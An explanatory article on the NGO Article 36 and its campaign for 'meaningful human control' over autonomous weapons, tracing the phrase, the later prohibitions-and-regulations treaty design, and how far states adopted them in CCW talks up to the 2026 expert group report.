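# Article 36's influence on international rules for autonomous weapons

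## What did Article 36 want to change, and how can its influence be judged?

Article 36 is a small British non-governmental organisation that works for international rules on weapons. Its best-known contribution to the debate on autonomous weapons is the phrase "meaningful human control", which it put forward in 2013 together with a call for a treaty. Governments have since used, debated and reworded the phrase, but as of December 2026 they have not agreed on a treaty.

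Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash founded the organisation in 2011, according to *Article 36*, its entry in the UIA's yearbook of international organisations. Both came from the campaign against cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area and are banned by a 2008 treaty. Nash told UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, in 2014 that they wanted to be free to take up any weapon that needed attention. They named the organisation after article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to review the legality of new weapons before adopting them. In *Human control and autonomous weapons*, a summary of four papers from 2016, the organisation argued that for autonomous weapons, these national reviews cannot replace a boundary that all states share.

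As of September 2025, Article 36's team page listed nine people, two of them consultants. Most worked on the bombing of populated areas, and only Moyes's entry gave autonomous weapons as a current subject. An organisation that small has to work through others. In *Networks in Arms*, a 2012 post on the blog Duck of Minerva, Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who studies advocacy networks, described Article 36 as the first international NGO to call officially for a ban on autonomous weapons. Carpenter predicted, a year before the phrase "meaningful human control" appeared, that Article 36's influence would come from its position between small single-weapon campaigns and large bodies such as Human Rights Watch.

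### Autonomous weapons and the treaty that might cover them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. UN documents often call these "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Simpler, related weapons have existed for years. *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, Article 36's 2013 memo to diplomats, gives the example of sensor-fused artillery shells. A commander chooses an area and fires. The shell's sensors search that area for something like the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the shell strikes the first match. The commander doesn't choose the particular vehicle, and a tractor, lorry or school bus also has a warm engine. The commander stays in control because the area is small and the search is short. Article 36 feared that better sensors and software would be used to justify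 larger areas and longer searches.

States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. They held informal meetings from 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts has led the discussions since 2017. The convention's bans and restrictions are in protocols attached to it, of which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counts five so far. Any party may propose another. The parties then negotiate and adopt a text together, but each state decides for itself whether to join, so the protocols have different numbers of parties. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, updated in March 2025, lists 128 parties to the convention, 111 to the protocol on blinding lasers and 99 to the one on explosive remnants of war. The laser protocol is a helpful precedent for campaigners because it banned a weapon before anyone had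 used it.

The difficult step is adopting a text together. The CCW decides by consensus rather than by vote, so a proposal passes only if no party objects. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) noted that all 128 parties must agree. A single government can therefore block a protocol or demand a weaker text in return for not objecting. In 2014, Nash complained to UNA-UK that states wanting a minimal outcome too often abused the consensus rule, and argued for the option of a vote when talks deadlock.

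### The 2013 proposal

The proposal began as a response to a British government promise. On 26 March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a defence minister, told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems would always be under human control. Four weeks later Article 36 hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition now called Stop Killer Robots. Article 36 published a paper on British policy the same day, according to its *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013).

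That paper, Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), set the minister's promise beside a Ministry of Defence doctrine note from 2011. According to the note, letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" and would be legal if the system properly assessed the legal principles. The promise and the note could be compatible because "human control" had no fixed meaning. Someone always sets some parameters for a mission, so under a loose enough definition every weapon is under human control. Article 36 asked the government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks, to spell out what that involved, and to accept that a treaty was necessary. It named three minimum requirements. The people planning an attack need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting a target, the objective and the weapon's effects.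 A human operator has to start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack have to be accountable for the result.

The idea of human control was in British policy before Article 36 took it up. The organisation added a threshold ("meaningful"), a unit to which it applies ("individual attacks") and the demand that both become law. In its *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014* (2014), it said that a treaty would create a positive obligation of human control, which would in itself prohibit weapons that operate without it.

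In a 2016 paper, *Key elements of meaningful human control*, Article 36 reasoned that people worry about autonomy because of the human role it removes, so policy should first describe that role and then assess any technology against it. This starting point is unusual. A treaty on landmines can begin by defining a landmine, but autonomous weapons were harder to define because autonomy comes in degrees and many of the weapons were hypothetical. Article 36 also expected this approach to keep states with different hopes for the technology in the discussion.

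Article 36's founders had seen a similar approach work in the cluster munition negotiations. According to *The roles of civil society in the development of standards* (Rappert, Moyes and colleagues, 2012), negotiators there stopped asking what to restrict and began to demand arguments for what to allow. A requirement of human control puts a similar burden on whoever wants a weapon, who has to show how a person controls it. But the approach is somewhat circular. Article 36 proposed that states define LAWS as systems with elements of autonomy that lack the necessary human control. On that definition, nobody can say whether a given weapon qualifies until states settle how much control is necessary, so the dispute over definitions remains.

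"Over individual attacks" is the most demanding part of the phrase. Under international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, many of a commander's duties apply to each attack. Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to verify the objective, weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and call the attack off in certain circumstances. Article 36 insisted that these rules address humans. A machine carries out a process that a commander has anticipated, which is different from applying the law. One attack may include several explosions and several targets, but it needs some limit in space and time. If a week-long sweep of a province counted as a single attack, one legal judgement at the outset would cover everything that followed, and the commander would still appear to comply with every rule. Requiring control over each individual attack is a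 way to rule out that interpretation.

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) derives the requirement for meaningful human control from two premises. The first is that people broadly reject a machine that applies force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts, without understanding why, does not have control in any substantive sense. "Meaningful" therefore requires more control than that person has, but does not specify how much more. Critics found the word vague. Article 36 replied that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" would be just as vague until states spelled out the control they had in mind. This is a fair defence of the word, but it does less to answer the worry that an open term lets governments agree on language while disagreeing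 about what it requires.

The same 2016 paper maintains that the organisation had always presented the phrase as a way to structure debate, not as a conclusion. That is hard to reconcile with the 2013 paper, which asked a government to commit to the phrase and to back a treaty. The difference affects any verdict on influence, because the phrase succeeded as a way to structure debate once diplomats were arguing about it, but it needed to become law to meet the 2013 aim.

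### What control would consist of

By April 2016 the three requirements had grown into four elements. Moyes developed the thinking with Heather Roff, an academic, under a grant from the Future of Life Institute to Arizona State University, and presented it to a CCW meeting in Geneva. As Article 36 set them out, the elements are:

1. Technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent, so that it behaves as expected, fails without causing harm that people want to avoid, and makes sense to its users.
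2. Accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the weapon (including what kinds of object it will treat as a target) and the place where it will operate.
3. Timely human judgement and action, with the potential to intervene in time.
4. Accountability, both for the commander and for the wider system that produces the weapon and supplies the information.

A loitering munition shows how the elements work. It is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until its sensors detect something that matches its target description, then dives into it. A commander might set one to attack armoured vehicles. In one use, it searches four square kilometres of farmland for an hour, just after a reconnaissance flight. In another, the same sensors and software, on an airframe that can stay up longer, search ten thousand square kilometres of towns and roads for three days.

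Predictability depends on the surroundings as much as on the machine, so it can differ between the two cases even if the software is equally reliable and the crew understands it equally well. Over the farmland the sensors detect a handful of objects that the commander already knows about, while over the larger area they detect thousands that nobody has checked. Article 36 stated the general rule that, in equally complex environments, a larger area and a longer operation reduce human control.

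The commander's information becomes even less reliable when the weapon operates for longer. If it operates for an hour over a few fields, the commander can find out whether anyone lives nearby and whether there is a tractor that might match the target profile. Over three days, people and vehicles arrive that were not there at launch. The commander's intentions may also change, for instance if a ceasefire begins.

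A commander who launches the munition over the farmland is judging a particular attack on fresh information, so the lack of a recall button might not matter much. By the second day of the long search, that judgement is out of date, and the commander would need a working link to the munition and enough warning to use it. Even then, it is doubtful that a vehicle hit on the third day is part of the attack the commander assessed on the first.

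This weakens accountability. In both cases a commander signed the order, but the commander in the long search could not have foreseen the strike. An investigator would then have to look to the people who wrote the target profile or supplied the intelligence. Article 36 wants accountability to reach them as well, which is difficult when none of them chose the target.

The short search plausibly passes and the long one fails, mainly on information and judgement. Most real cases would fall between the two. The 2016 paper gives no maximum area or duration, and it acknowledges that a large stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a small piece of land. The elements can be used to rank two uses of a weapon, but they do not set the line between lawful and unlawful use, which Article 36 left to states.

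### Five tests of influence

An advocacy group can change how diplomats talk without changing what armies do. Five questions keep the possible kinds of success apart.

1. Did states adopt the words? This is the easiest test to check and the cheapest to pass.
2. Did they accept the content, meaning informed and timely human judgement over each attack, under whatever name? Article 36 itself treated this as more important than the choice of adjective.
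3. Did proposals for new rules take the design it wanted? In 2014 that was one positive obligation. The current aim, in Article 36's *Autonomous Weapons*, is an instrument that prohibits unacceptable systems and ensures meaningful human control over all others.
4. Did any of this become binding law?
5. Did armed forces and manufacturers change their conduct? In 2013 Article 36 predicted that a treaty would stigmatise such weapons and so restrain even states that stayed outside it. Outsiders can rarely check, since Britain, for one, publishes neither its weapon reviews nor its rules of engagement.

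### Why credit is hard to assign

A "yes" to any of these questions shows that something changed, but not who changed it. Article 36 worked inside a coalition from the start, and its partners took up the phrase within months. In November 2013, Human Rights Watch (2013) told CCW states that there should always be meaningful human control over "targeting and kill decisions", a version that already left out individual attacks. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) later addressed the concept at length. People also moved between the organisations. Moyes coordinated Stop Killer Robots through to 2024, according to Article 36's team page, and the coalition's head of policy previously worked at Article 36, according to the ICRC author profile *Elizabeth Minor*. For those years, it may not make sense to separate the organisation's influence from the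 coalition's.

Other organisations developed the idea of meaningful human control alongside Article 36. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, held a meeting on it in May 2014, and UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* lists Moyes as one of fifteen participants. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which had far greater standing among governments, was making its own case for limits on autonomy. In an April 2016 speech, recounted in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons systems*, the head of its arms unit reported broad agreement among states that humans must keep control over the use of force, for legal, ethical or military reasons. States that wanted control for military reasons did not need campaigners to give them a reason.

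State funding also makes Article 36's influence harder to judge. Article 36's *Who we are* lists funders including the foreign ministries of Austria, Norway and Switzerland, Ireland's aid programme, the Holy See and a British government arms control centre. The list gives no sums, dates or projects, so some of that money may have had nothing to do with autonomous weapons, and the organisation describes its work as independent of its funders. But when a funder later repeats Article 36's position, it may have been persuaded, or it may have already held that view and paid for expertise to advance it.

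Article 36 itself is more confident, claiming to have "pioneered the concept" and saying that the framework has become central to international discussions. The 2016 paper says that the organisation coined the full phrase, "meaningful human control over individual attacks", which fits the dates of the documents from 2013. But Article 36 has an interest in presenting the framework as central, so that claim needs evidence from states' own texts.

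Distinctive wording is the most useful evidence of Article 36's influence. The phrase "human control" alone proves little, because a British minister was using it before Article 36 published its proposal. The word "meaningful" is stronger evidence, though a state could have picked it up from Human Rights Watch or UNIDIR. A requirement that applies to individual attacks, or that limits area and duration because they affect what a commander can know, points more specifically to Article 36's arguments. Even then, states might have reached a similar rule without Article 36.

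## How far did states adopt "meaningful human control"?

Most governments that have spoken about autonomous weapons accept that people must keep some control over them. Fewer use Article 36's phrase, and there seems to be no reliable count of those that do. CCW parties have not used the word "meaningful" in any of the principles or elements on human control they have agreed. The text they adopted in September 2026 calls for "control and human judgment" instead, and Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that those words create no new legal standard.

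### Counting the states

The fullest survey of national positions is Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020). It lists 97 countries that had set out views on autonomous weapons in a multilateral forum since 2013, 30 of which had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The survey gives no figure for support for human control, reporting only that a "vast majority" of the 97 regarded human decision-making, control or judgment as critical. This category is broad enough to include both states that want a person to approve the launch of a weapon and states that want control over every attack.

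Human Rights Watch's entries for individual countries show how hard it is to count use of the phrase itself. In the first 22 entries alphabetically, from Algeria to the Czech Republic, it links nine countries to "meaningful human control". It quotes the words from a national statement only for Argentina and the Czech Republic. For the other seven (Algeria, Austria, Brazil, Cambodia, Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica) it paraphrases, and "meaningful human control" is also its own preferred term. Three of those seven, Austria, Brazil and Chile, formally proposed in August 2018 to negotiate a treaty ensuring meaningful human control over a weapon's critical functions. Other governments among the 22 made a similar point in different words. Canada's armed forces promised "appropriate human involvement", and Bulgaria wanted a human to make the ultimate decision to take a life.

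A government could endorse meaningful human control without supporting Article 36's other demand, a new treaty to secure it, as the Czech Republic and Cambodia did. China, by contrast, is among the 30 countries that called for a ban, but its entry records no position on human control. It later limited its call to a ban on using the weapons.

For the years before 2020, there are descriptions of states' support for human control but apparently no separate tallies. Human Rights Watch saw "strong interest or convergence" on human control at every CCW meeting from 2014 to 2019. Later monitoring comes from Automated Decision Research, which is Stop Killer Robots' research team and was created in 2021, according to the coalition's *Research and monitoring*. The team's paper, *Convergences in state positions on human control*, finds much common ground among states that variously ask for "meaningful",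 "sufficient" or "appropriate" control, but its summary gives no totals. The team's best-known figure, 129 countries in April 2025 as cited in *The Political Landscape* (2025), counts support for a treaty rather than for human control.

Both trackers therefore come from the campaign's side. They rely on public statements, which anyone can check, but campaigners have a reason to read ambiguous statements as support.

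### The American alternative

The US Department of Defense had its own phrase before Article 36 published its proposal. Its Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The word "appropriate" lets the level of human judgment vary. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare*, the United States disputes the usefulness of a test of meaningful human control because it sees no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for weapons. A crew with seconds to stop an incoming missile has a different role from a planner who sends a drone to look for a convoy. The United States also had a legal motive. In its view, international humanitarian law does not prohibit a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself, so a separate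 control requirement could restrict weapons it considers lawful.

American delegates at the CCW preferred "judgment" to "control" because, they argued, an operator could control every function of a weapon and still exercise hardly any judgement, by reflexively approving whatever strike the system recommended. Roff and Moyes had made almost the same point with their "fire" button example, so the dispute was mainly about who sets the standard. Under the American phrase, each military decides what is appropriate and can count judgement exercised during design, testing and the decision to deploy. Article 36 wanted a shared legal minimum that applied to each attack.

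A national policy is also easier to change than a treaty. The directive's current version dates from 2023. In June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, but no new version had appeared by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a story from the Chinese news agency Xinhua based on reporting by The Washington Post.

### The 2019 guiding principles

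In November 2019 CCW parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, two of which directly concern the human role. Under one, human responsibility for decisions on the use of these weapons "must be retained", because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. This makes humans accountable for an attack, but a state can still hold a commander responsible for a weapon that the commander could not control after launch.

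The other principle concerns "human-machine interaction", a broader term than control. This interaction "may take various forms" at various stages of a weapon's life, and it should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with applicable international law. A government can therefore satisfy the principle without giving anyone control over a particular attack, if it concludes that careful design, testing and a legal review are enough for the weapon to comply. Human Rights Watch presented the principle as a reflection of the convergence on human control. That plausibly describes what many delegations wanted, but the principle does not contain the word "control".

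### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

The Group of Governmental Experts came closer to Article 36's position when it began work on the set of elements in 2024. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drafted the rolling text. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the version of 8 November 2024 treated human control and judgement as essential and prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". Its structure was close to that of the positive obligation Article 36 had proposed in 2014.

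"Context-appropriate" was closer to the language of governments that disliked a fixed standard. Britain's Ministry of Defence had promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in its 2022 policy on military AI, and the United States also used "appropriate". Article 36 could hardly object to considering context, since its own elements of control depend on where and for how long a weapon operates. But "context-appropriate" sets no minimum, so a government can accept the term and still conclude that a particular context needs very little control.

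Delegations spent much of 2025 discussing what "meaningful human control" meant. The chair wrote a background paper on the term, which is listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025). Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) recorded that states were still debating it in September. Liu's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), written from outside the campaign, named how to ensure human control as one of the main remaining disagreements.

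The December 2025 version kept the formula but moved it. According to the chair, as reported in Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026), it went from the part of the text on existing legal obligations to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. That looked like a gain for supporters of new rules, because it implied that the requirement added something to existing law. But the earlier prohibition seems to have gone. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025) puts the formula in its own paragraph, after the prohibitions. At the January consultation that Acheson described, one delegation argued that states should prohibit systems that do not allow meaningful or context-appropriate control.

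The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) described paragraph 36 of the draft report, as it stood by July 2026, as requiring human judgement and control and then listing four practical measures. Paragraph 39(c) required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapons function. The ICRC asked states to keep all of these provisions, and described the life-cycle requirements, including adequate predictability and reliability, as essential to making human control meaningful.

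The measures addressed some of Article 36's oldest concerns, including the area a weapon searches and how long it operates. Like Article 36's own elements, they contained no numbers. During the September session, the ICRC argued against weakening the measures further because the draft already set no precise limit on area or duration. The group had recommended limits on duration, geographical scope and scale in its 2023 report, so these ideas had entered the agreed language before the rolling text existed.

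### Why the order of the words mattered

When the group met for its last week, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the chair suggested replacing "human judgment and control" with "control and human judgment". "Human" could describe both nouns in the old wording, but it clearly describes only "judgment" in the new one.

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the debate, shows why governments cared. Israel welcomed the new order because the old one could be read as implying continuous human control over a weapon while it operates. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. The British delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a military needs. Greece, Panama and Canada preferred the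 original wording but said they could accept the change. Canada's condition was that the paragraph keep the human role in deciding how much control was necessary. Portugal had objected that control must be inherently human.

Singapore raised a practical problem with a related proposal for people to keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. An air defence system may face threats that arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene meaningfully. The ICRC answered this kind of difficulty by saying that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the machine directly. This requirement is close to Article 36's "individual attacks", and it would allow an automatic defence system if its users had confined it in advance to a situation they understood.

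Campaigners had noticed the move away from "meaningful". UNODA's meeting page (2026) lists a side event on 1 September about the "Retreat from 'Meaningful'", with a speaker from Stop Killer Robots.

### What survived the last closed session

On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft. He kept the paragraph on predictability and the related terms because many delegations valued it, and added explanations because others did not regard the terms as agreed legal language. According to that day's United Nations transcript, Switzerland called the draft a minimum basis and warned against further deletions. The US delegate approved of the overall approach and described the remaining legal work as "a technical exercise". Russia's delegate wanted more "fine-tuning".

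The final changes went well beyond that. US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the last day, with UN cameras off and civil society observers out of the room, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). IANS, an Indian news agency, was relaying a Washington Post investigation based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. Two diplomatic sources had also told the Reuters journalist Le Poidevin about late American and Russian changes and deletions. The group adopted the report in the early hours of 5 September, but it is dated 4 September because the chair had stopped the clock.

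The table shows what happened to the provisions closest to human control. It draws on the news reports, Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), and the chair's presentation of the result a week later, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

| Provision | Outcome | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
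| Control and human judgment as a requirement for legal compliance | Kept | Chair; Human Rights Watch |
| Measures specifying how people exercise them | Kept, in some form | Chair |
| Ability to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects | Kept | Chair |
| Human review of AI-identified targets before an attack | Deleted | Washington Post, via IANS |
| Predictability and reliability | Deleted | Human Rights Watch; Washington Post, via IANS |
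| Explainability and traceability | Deleted | Human Rights Watch |

The evidence is weakest for the deletion of human review, which rests on the Post's reporting and is not in Human Rights Watch's list of losses. The loss of predictability is better documented and matters more for Article 36, which in 2016 listed predictable, reliable and transparent technology as the first element of control. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation told the group two days before the deletion that predictability, explainability and traceability were foundations of meaningful human control. The requirement that users be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects may restore part of what was lost, but it does not explicitly require weapons to behave reliably.

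Before the report was adopted, Türkiye's delegate said that its references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL", according to the United Nations transcript. The delegate added that they should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. This statement does not bind other governments, and the report itself is not binding, but the statement shows how little a government had to concede to accept the wording. Russia took a similar line a week later. A simple count of governments that support human control would include Russia, because its delegate called such control an important element in complying with the law. But the delegate also saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted states to choose the forms and methods of control for themselves.

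### Was the concept too vague?

Scholars had argued for years about whether a phrase as open-ended as "meaningful human control" could be useful in law. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an academic group that belongs to the campaign, called it a point of "overwhelming consensus". They credit Article 36 with putting human control at the centre of the debate. They argue that the phrase succeeded because people without technical knowledge could understand it and because its ambiguity helped bridge opposing positions. It also meant that diplomats did not have to define autonomy first.

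Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre were more cautious in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). Scharre had led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 directive. The pair observed that some supporters understood the phrase as a way to apply existing law, while others wanted a new principle alongside it. They also warned against a standard so demanding that ordinary weapons would fail it. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof accepted in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) that the idea was very popular, but found little agreement on what it required. Crootof proposed that existing humanitarian law should set the minimum.

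In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Merel Ekelhof based her objection on military practice. In a planned air strike, analysts, lawyers, planners and commanders settle most of the important questions before take-off. The pilot may release a guided bomb at coordinates that other people chose, without seeing the target. Someone who assessed only the last person to act would find little human control in an operation that militaries consider tightly controlled. This is a good argument against some versions of meaningful human control, but it has less force against Article 36's version, which covers the people who plan an attack as well as the person who launches it.

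Defenders of the open term reply that it let governments with incompatible views discuss the same subject. The 2026 text partly supports their argument, since the United States, Russia, Israel and Austria all joined a consensus that control and human judgment are necessary. But Horowitz and Scharre had asked whether the phrase restates the law or adds to it, and the 2026 wording supports the first reading, because it ties control to compliance with law that already applies. Crootof wanted the concept to include existing law as a minimum, but on Türkiye's reading it adds nothing to that law. The British argument for a wider set of institutional controls resembles Ekelhof's account of targeting, but it helped to justify loosening the link between "human" and "control".

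The vagueness of the original phrase at most partly explains this result. The drafts of 2024 to 2026 were more specific, and the closed session removed some of their most specific requirements. A precise definition in 2014 would have faced the same consensus rule and many of the same objections, and might have ended the discussion much earlier.

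## How did a mix of prohibitions and regulations become the usual proposal?

When the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013, it called for a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons, a simpler demand than the one it makes now. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, found in 2015 that only a few states were ready even to discuss such a ban, and that most were still working out their positions. States generally agreed on preventing the use of autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international law. This required little of them, because such use was already illegal, but the same idea later became the core of the prohibitions they could agree on.

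To ban a category of weapon, states also have to say what belongs to it. Armed forces already owned many weapons that fire in response to sensor data, including naval mines, certain torpedoes and missile defences. A definition wide enough to cover the worrying future systems would probably cover these as well, which alarmed the states that relied on them. A narrow definition would leave out some of the worrying systems. Germany proposed one limited to systems that evaluate a changing situation without pre-defined goals and decide for themselves how to proceed. Under that definition, a weapon that searched for people by their body heat for weeks would fall outside the ban if someone had fixed its goals in advance.

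### Article 36's alternative

Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019) offered a way round this dispute. Moyes, who wrote it, sorted weapons by what the commander specifies. Guns, ordinary artillery shells and aircraft bombs apply force to a "where and when", meaning that a person decides that something should explode at a certain place and time. Other weapons apply force to a "what". The commander releases or places them, and they strike when their sensors detect something that matches a stored description, which Moyes called a target profile.

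A profile is only a stand-in for the intended target. An anti-vehicle mine meant for tanks and lorries might explode under anything that presses down with more than 150 kilograms, including a loaded farm cart. Users of such weapons therefore cannot be sure what will match the profile, or where and when the match will occur.

In a policy note that November, Article 36 (2019) built a structure for a treaty on this basis:

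1. The treaty covers every system that applies force on the basis of sensor data when no person has evaluated the data or set the time and place.
2. Within that category, it prohibits systems that use sensors to identify people as targets, and systems so complex that their users cannot meaningfully control them.
3. It places obligations on the use of all the others. Users have to understand what will trigger the weapon, including things they do not want to hit. They have to keep the area and duration small enough for their legal judgement to remain relevant, and set how many times the weapon may apply force in one attack.

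Under this structure, much less depends on the definition. A government can accept that its naval mines belong to the category without accepting that they should be illegal. Germany had proposed limiting the whole category to systems that set their own goals. Here, those systems become a prohibited group within a wider category, because they would presumably write their own target profiles, and Article 36 wanted to prohibit systems whose profiles change during use without a commander's approval.

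Article 36's *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024), a submission to the UN Secretary-General, applied this mix of prohibitions and regulations to missile defences such as Iron Dome. These systems count as autonomous weapons because a computer matches incoming objects to a profile and fires. They would remain legal because their crews understand what triggers them, control where and for how long they operate, and aim them at weapons rather than people. Article 36 told states that they no longer needed to worry about a ban on such systems.

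The submission also made clear that the category depends on how equipment is used. The same armed drone is part of an autonomous weapon system when a separate computer picks its target, but not when an operator does. This fits Article 36's concern with human control, but unlike under a landmine ban, an inspector could not tell from the drone alone whether its owner was obeying the treaty.

### The two prohibitions

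The ban on targeting people goes furthest beyond existing law. Maya Brehm made the case for it in Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019). Under humanitarian law, a person's status and behaviour determine whether they are a lawful target. Nobody may attack a soldier who is surrendering or unconscious, and civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A sensor might detect a rifle, but that does not establish whether a soldier is surrendering or a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting.

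One answer is to clear civilians from the area first. Brehm objected that this shifts the burden of proof, because people who stay behind would have to show they are not targets, whereas the law requires an attacker to presume, when in doubt, that a person is protected. Another answer is to wait for better sensors. Brehm called this "techno-solutionism" and argued that even an accurate machine would kill people without anyone considering them as individuals at the time.

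That moral argument is hard to limit to anti-personnel weapons, because a weapon aimed at a tank also kills its crew. Brehm accepted that many of the objections apply to both, but thought that attacks on objects might be justifiable in limited circumstances. States have made similar distinctions before, such as by treating anti-personnel mines more strictly than anti-vehicle mines. The argument about accuracy is less secure, because Brehm's doubt that a machine could reliably tell fighters from civilians is partly a prediction about technology. If a machine could do this, and did it better than frightened soldiers, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

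The ban on uncontrollable systems became less specific over time. The 2019 note suggested that the ban might cover target profiles built by machine learning if commanders could not know which characteristics would trigger an attack. Much modern image recognition has this problem, so such a ban could have ruled out a large share of new weapons. By 2024 Article 36 wanted the treaty to state a general rule that users must sufficiently understand a system, and to leave particular kinds of machine learning for later evaluation. A short, general treaty would be easier to negotiate and would go out of date more slowly. It would also leave states to judge their own systems, much as they do now in national weapon reviews.

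### Who proposed what, and when

The main proposals came in this order:

- **August 2018:** Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a treaty on meaningful human control.
- **August and November 2019:** Article 36 published its papers on target profiles and the structure of regulation. Also in November, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots set out elements for a treaty that combined a general obligation with prohibitions and positive obligations. Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic elaborated these in 2020, with "meaningful human control over the use of force" as the general obligation.
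- **September 2020:** States that favoured new law generally called for a combination of prohibitions and regulations at a CCW meeting, according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Areas of Alignment* (2021).
- **May 2021:** The ICRC recommended bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with limits on the use of all others.
- **July 2022:** France, Germany and five other European states proposed a "two-tier" approach. It would outlaw systems that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other systems with autonomous features.
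- **February 2023:** Latin American and Caribbean states, meeting in Costa Rica, called for a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations.
- **March 2023:** The United States, Britain and several allies submitted draft articles containing prohibitions and other measures, all based on existing humanitarian law.

Article 36 published its two-part structure earlier than the ICRC and every group of states that proposed one from 2020 onwards, so it could have influenced all of them. In October 2020, Article 36 (2020) was already telling diplomats that much in that year's national submissions could support its approach.

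The publication dates don't separate Article 36's influence from the coalition's, because both published in the same month and Article 36 was a member of the coalition. Article 36 was partly following others in its position on targeting people. Brehm quoted an earlier ICRC suggestion that ethical concerns might rule out anti-personnel autonomous weapons, and cited a German army paper from October 2019 that had singled them out. The combination of prohibitions and regulations is older than the debate over autonomous weapons. The CCW's protocol on landmines bans some types and restricts the use of others, so a diplomat could have arrived at the same design from the convention's existing rules.

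The way people describe the weapons is more distinctive evidence. Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people* (2023) refers readers to two Article 36 papers for an explanation of target profiles, and the coalition also promoted Article 36's illustrated leaflet on how to structure a treaty. Article 36's influence within the coalition is therefore documented. An ICRC position paper (2026) explains autonomous weapons through "generalized target profiles", which mean that the user cannot know exactly whom or what the weapon will strike. This is very close to Moyes's analysis, but the ICRC could have found the term without Article 36, since Moyes noted in 2019 that it was already in use at the CCW and in the defence sector.

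### One form, several meanings

By May 2024, Article 36 was describing the two-tier approach as "the predominant orientation" in international discussions. That seems right about the general structure, but governments differ widely on what they would prohibit and what they would regulate.

In the ICRC's version, the prohibitions add to existing law. Nothing in humanitarian law currently says that a weapon may not select people as targets, so a ban would remove an option that armed forces now have. The Franco-German prohibition sounds equally firm but might cover hardly anything. As Article 36 had pointed out to the British government in 2013, someone always sets some parameters for a mission, so it is hard to think of a weapon that a military would use "completely outside" human control. Article 36 gave one of its publications the title *Completely outside human control?*

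The American-led proposal banned autonomous weapons that humanitarian law already forbids, such as those that are inherently indiscriminate. Writing out how the law applies to a new technology can help military lawyers and make some interpretations harder to defend. But a state could support the proposal without agreeing to give up any weapon it could lawfully use. A count of governments that favour "prohibitions and regulations" would therefore include both states that want a new treaty to change what armies may do and states that want to prevent that change.

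### What the 2026 elements contain

The set of elements that CCW parties worked on from 2024 to 2026 combines prohibitions with regulations. Bonnie Docherty praised the draft's "structure of prohibitions and regulations" in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September.

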